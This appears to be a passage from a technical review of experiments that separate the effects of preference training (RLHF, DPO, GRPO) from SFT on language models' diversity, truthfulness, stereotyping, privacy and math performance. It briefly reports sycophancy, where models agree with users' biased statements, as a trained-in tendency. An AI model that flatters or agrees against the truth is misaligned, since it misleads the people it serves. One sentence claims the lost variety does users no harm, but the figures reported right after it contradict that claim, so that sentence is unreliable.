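Researchers can isolate preference training by copying one SFT model and giving each copy a different preference step. The copies share their pretraining, their SFT and anything they learned from a teacher model, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Released stage checkpoints also isolate the step, but outsiders can't change how the developer ran it. In their own runs, researchers can change the data or the algorithm and test whether preference training causes the patterns found in released pairs.

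### RLHF and the variety of summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For a third version, they used the fine-tuned model without PPO to generate 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This "best-of-16" version uses a reward model without reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effects of the two.

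GPT-4 judged each summary against a reference summary. RLHF beat SFT both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which weren't in the training data, and best-of-16 beat both methods. All three did worse on news by a similar amount, so RLHF improved the summaries but didn't reduce the drop in performance on a new kind of text. In a second task, instruction following, performance on the most unfamiliar prompts dropped less with RLHF than with SFT.

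To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings using embeddings, and checked how often the summaries contradicted each other. RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied in wording and meaning, but no less likely to contradict each other. It also made summaries of different posts more alike, though the effect was smaller. The best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike.

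In theory, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. But when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied. Real PPO runs can therefore differ from the ideal RLHF solution. Researchers testing text-davinci-003 had theorized that the KL penalty protects entropy, and this result also counts against that theory.

On the instruction task, they found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model for this task was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which is itself an RLHF model.

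Results from Olmo 3's stage checkpoints partly match this experiment. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO reduced the Instruct model's variety most on tasks such as summarizing, but the Think model had little variety left after SFT. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF only with SFT, so their result doesn't show how much variety SFT had removed before RLHF began.

The two studies report different effects on wording. In Olmo 3, wording generally stayed as varied as before or became more varied, while meanings converged. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs. Reports of lost variety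 should therefore include the measure used.

Losing some of this variety also does users no harm, because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

### Five traits after SFT, PPO and DPO

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tracked five traits through the stages of training in three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the same SFT model. The percentages below are relative changes from the base model, averaged over the four models and both methods.

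| Trait | Test | Overall change | Where most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continuing provocative sentences | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Recognizing 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% fewer misses | Gains in both steps |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
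| Privacy | Revealing details it was told to protect | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |

The paper attributes all these changes to RLHF, its term for the whole procedure, including SFT. Its measurements show that SFT caused most of the rise in stereotyping and most of the fall in truthfulness. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy leads the models to agree with stereotypes. If so, the result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy in released models comes mostly from SFT.

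A simpler possible explanation for two of the changes is that the model learned to say "Yes" more often. The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees with a biased statement, so "Yes" is always the biased answer. The ethics test asks whether an action is morally wrong, and since every action in it is wrong, "Yes" is always correct. Saying "Yes" more often would therefore make the model look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether this happened.

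The experiment also shows how the split between SFT and preference training can vary. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's own text, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations. The last column gives SFT's share of the total drop in perplexity, first for the PPO model and then for the DPO model.

| Model | Base | SFT | PPO | DPO | SFT's share of the drop |
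|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 | 92%, 82% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 | 40%, 37% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 | 75%, 89% |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 | 42%, 64% |

All four models narrowed at both steps, but SFT's share of the narrowing ranged from 37% to 92% even though the data were the same. The researchers set the SFT learning rate 50 times lower for the two largest models than for the smallest, which may explain the range better than differences between the models do.

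### Tracing a trait to training examples

Li and colleagues also estimated which training examples caused the changes. They used influence functions, which approximate what would happen to a model's loss on a test example z′ if a training example z counted slightly more:

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that giving z more weight would raise the loss on z′. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed each model's weight changes into small matrices. The test examples were the model's own answers from before and after a training step. PPO doesn't directly link a comparison to the language model's weights, so for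 PPO they traced the reward model instead.

The score for each step and trait is an average of the influences and lies between −1 and 1. For privacy in Pythia 6.9B, the scores were 0.040 for SFT, 0.088 for PPO and 0.124 for DPO, which fits the finding that the preference step caused most of the leakage. These scores are estimates, and testing them directly would mean removing the suspect examples and training again, which takes the compute that the method is meant to save.

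### Preference data against algorithm

Truthfulness rose rather than fell in another controlled experiment with HH-RLHF. When Ivison and colleagues applied DPO with this dataset to Tülu 2 13B, its truthfulness score increased from 56.6 to 65.6. Both studies used questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, but their SFT data differed. Li and colleagues had also used HH-RLHF answers for SFT, and that step caused most of the fall in truthfulness. Tülu 2 had been trained on a different SFT mixture, which raised its truthfulness from 32.7 to 56.6. Both results can therefore be correct for their own pipelines.

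Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of preference data generally mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The SFT model averaged 56.8 over six categories of tests. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. On the five datasets where they also ran PPO, PPO scored 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO. Scores for factual knowledge barely changed with any dataset, which suggests that preference training teaches a model little new information.

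Models trained with different algorithms can have similar average scores but differ widely on individual traits. With Nectar, a dataset of machine judgements, the DPO model scored 68.1 on truthfulness and the PPO model 60.1, although their overall averages differed by only 0.3. It therefore helps to know which algorithm a developer used as well as which dataset.

### When size and method change together

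Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared algorithms at several model sizes, in about 240 training runs. The runs started from Alibaba's tuned Qwen2.5 models and used grade-school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Further training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
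| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

The paper ranks the influences on performance by size. Model scale accounts for about 50 percentage points, and the training paradigm, such as SFT or preference training, accounts for about 10. Online training, in which the model learns from answers it writes during training, differs from offline training on a fixed dataset by about 9 points. The choice of loss function among DPO and its variants accounts for about 1 point.

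Comparing pairs that differ in both size and method can therefore be misleading. Suppose one developer releases a 1.5B pair tuned with DPO and another releases a 7B pair tuned with SimPO, and neither discloses its method. Based on the results in the table, tuning would raise the 1.5B model's score by 17.9 points and the 7B model's by 10.0. A researcher who later learned the methods might conclude that DPO works better. But SimPO beats DPO by 2 points at 7B, although it trails by 10 at 1.5B. Subtracting the starting score doesn't remove the effect of size, because the same method produces different gains at different sizes.

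The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Alibaba's starting models may differ in more than size, so scale may not account for all of the 50 points. The 3B model scored below the 1.5B model because its answers were often in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader gave it 62.9%. Format also explains much of SimPO's lead over SFT at 7B, since the two score about 80.9% and 80.3% with the lenient grader. On harder mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, five methods tested at 1.5B scored within 0.54 points of each other.

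The 1-point figure for the loss function has the weakest support. In a separate test at 1.5B parameters, Xiaoyi Li trained 20 versions of DPO five times each, and none significantly beat the original. But the original's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with a correction for 19 comparisons, a variant would need a lead of about 6 points to be significant. The best variant led by 4.1 points, and SimPO trailed by 11.5.

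The study also found an unusual form of pseudoreplication. A software bug made training ignore the random seed, so three supposedly separate DPO runs all scored exactly 51.18%. After the fix, three independent runs averaged 49.08%.

### The same DPO step from two starting points

The same preference training can have opposite effects on different starting checkpoints. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) applied identical DPO to the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, using comparisons that favoured harmless answers. They then scored the models' continuations of provocative text, where a higher score meant a less toxic continuation. The two versions scored 1.26 and 1.27 before DPO. Afterwards, the base model scored −3.70 and the tuned model scored 3.52.

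Running SFT instead of DPO on the same kind of data improved both models, to 1.86 and 1.98. The researchers suspect that a base model can't represent the preferences well enough for DPO to work.

### Reinforcement learning or better-chosen data

Reinforcement learning also changes which data a model learns from, and the data alone could explain its gains. Chaudhry (2026) tested this for RLVR in *Is It RL or Data?*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and number puzzles. A typical puzzle asks the model to take a range of whole numbers and apply a series of steps, such as keeping those divisible by 7 and multiplying each by 3. A program checks the final number.

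Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the base model and uses the correct ones for SFT. Labelers made a similar selection for OpenAI's FeedME. GRPO samples eight answers to each puzzle and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. GRPO therefore concentrates on puzzles that the model solves only sometimes.

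Before any training, Chaudhry registered a prediction that choosing such puzzles in advance would give rejection sampling most of GRPO's advantage. The prediction failed. Rejection sampling on 73 puzzles chosen this way scored 66.9% on new puzzles, slightly below the base model's 67.3% and 2.7 points below rejection sampling on the full set of 100. GRPO scored 77.8% after training on the same 73 puzzles. The scores for trained models are averages of three runs.

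A later experiment repeated rejection sampling for three rounds, drawing new answers from the latest model each time, and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, refreshes its samples 300 times and uses a higher learning rate, and any of these differences could contribute to the remaining gap. The experiment does count against one explanation, the choice of puzzles.

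In a single control run, GRPO with random rewards lowered the score to 47.7%, whereas random rewards had greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math in earlier work. Chaudhry also gave the models 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. The base model solved 98.0% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. This agrees with the finding from Oh and colleagues' training runs that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without raising coverage. But the base model left almost no room for a gain, so the test can't show whether GRPO could have extended coverage on harder puzzles.

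### RLHF at the end of an eight-stage recipe

Chang and colleagues report the final RLHF stage of Amazon's Rufus-Air separately. The model has 106 billion parameters, far more than the models in the other experiments. They used a public reward model, a penalty for long answers and 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. The stage raised scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges open-ended answers, from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. The mathematics and instruction-following scores they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

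RLHF raised Rufus-Air's creative writing score by 14.4 points, but comparing only finished models could hide this gain. The official GLM-4.5-Air, tuned from the same base model, scores 60.3 on creative writing, 7.3 points above Rufus-Air. Someone who saw only these two scores and knew only that Rufus-Air's training ended with RLHF might suspect that RLHF had hurt its creative writing.

The side effects were small partly because Chang and colleagues selected for this. They had tried other prompt sets, some of which led to worse coding, instruction following or scientific reasoning, and they kept a version that avoided this damage. Its results therefore describe a successful RLHF stage rather than a typical one. They also report no control run with the same amount of training on a reward unrelated to preferences, so the gain can't be separated into the effects of the reward model, the length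 penalty and further training.

### A clean cause or a realistic recipe

Apart from Rufus-Air, the main results come from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, because earlier work suggests that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. The reversal between SimPO and DPO at 7B is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating to larger models.

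The experiments overlap in their data. Li and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, Thakkar and colleagues and the Rufus-Air team all used HH-RLHF in some form, so if they agreed on an effect, the shared dataset could be the reason. Most of the base models also come from a few lineages, mainly Llama, Pythia, Mistral and Qwen.

Controlled runs also use much simpler recipes than commercial models do. A typical experiment has one round of SFT and one preference step, both on public data, while large developers may use private judgements, several rounds of preference training and many other stages. A controlled run can establish that preference training caused a change in its own setting. Applying that result to a commercial release means assuming that the release's data, size and starting checkpoint would not alter the effect, but the experiments with Tülu 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral show that each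 of these can alter it.

Cost explains much of the gap between experiments and commercial practice. Xiaoyi Li's 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $705. SFT for Rufus-Air alone took about 160,000 GPU-hours. But a company that has already paid for the earlier stages could repeat only the last one, starting several runs from the same checkpoint, varying the preference data and random seed, and including a control reward. That would give a clean comparison under a realistic recipe, and the company could publish the results without releasing the model.
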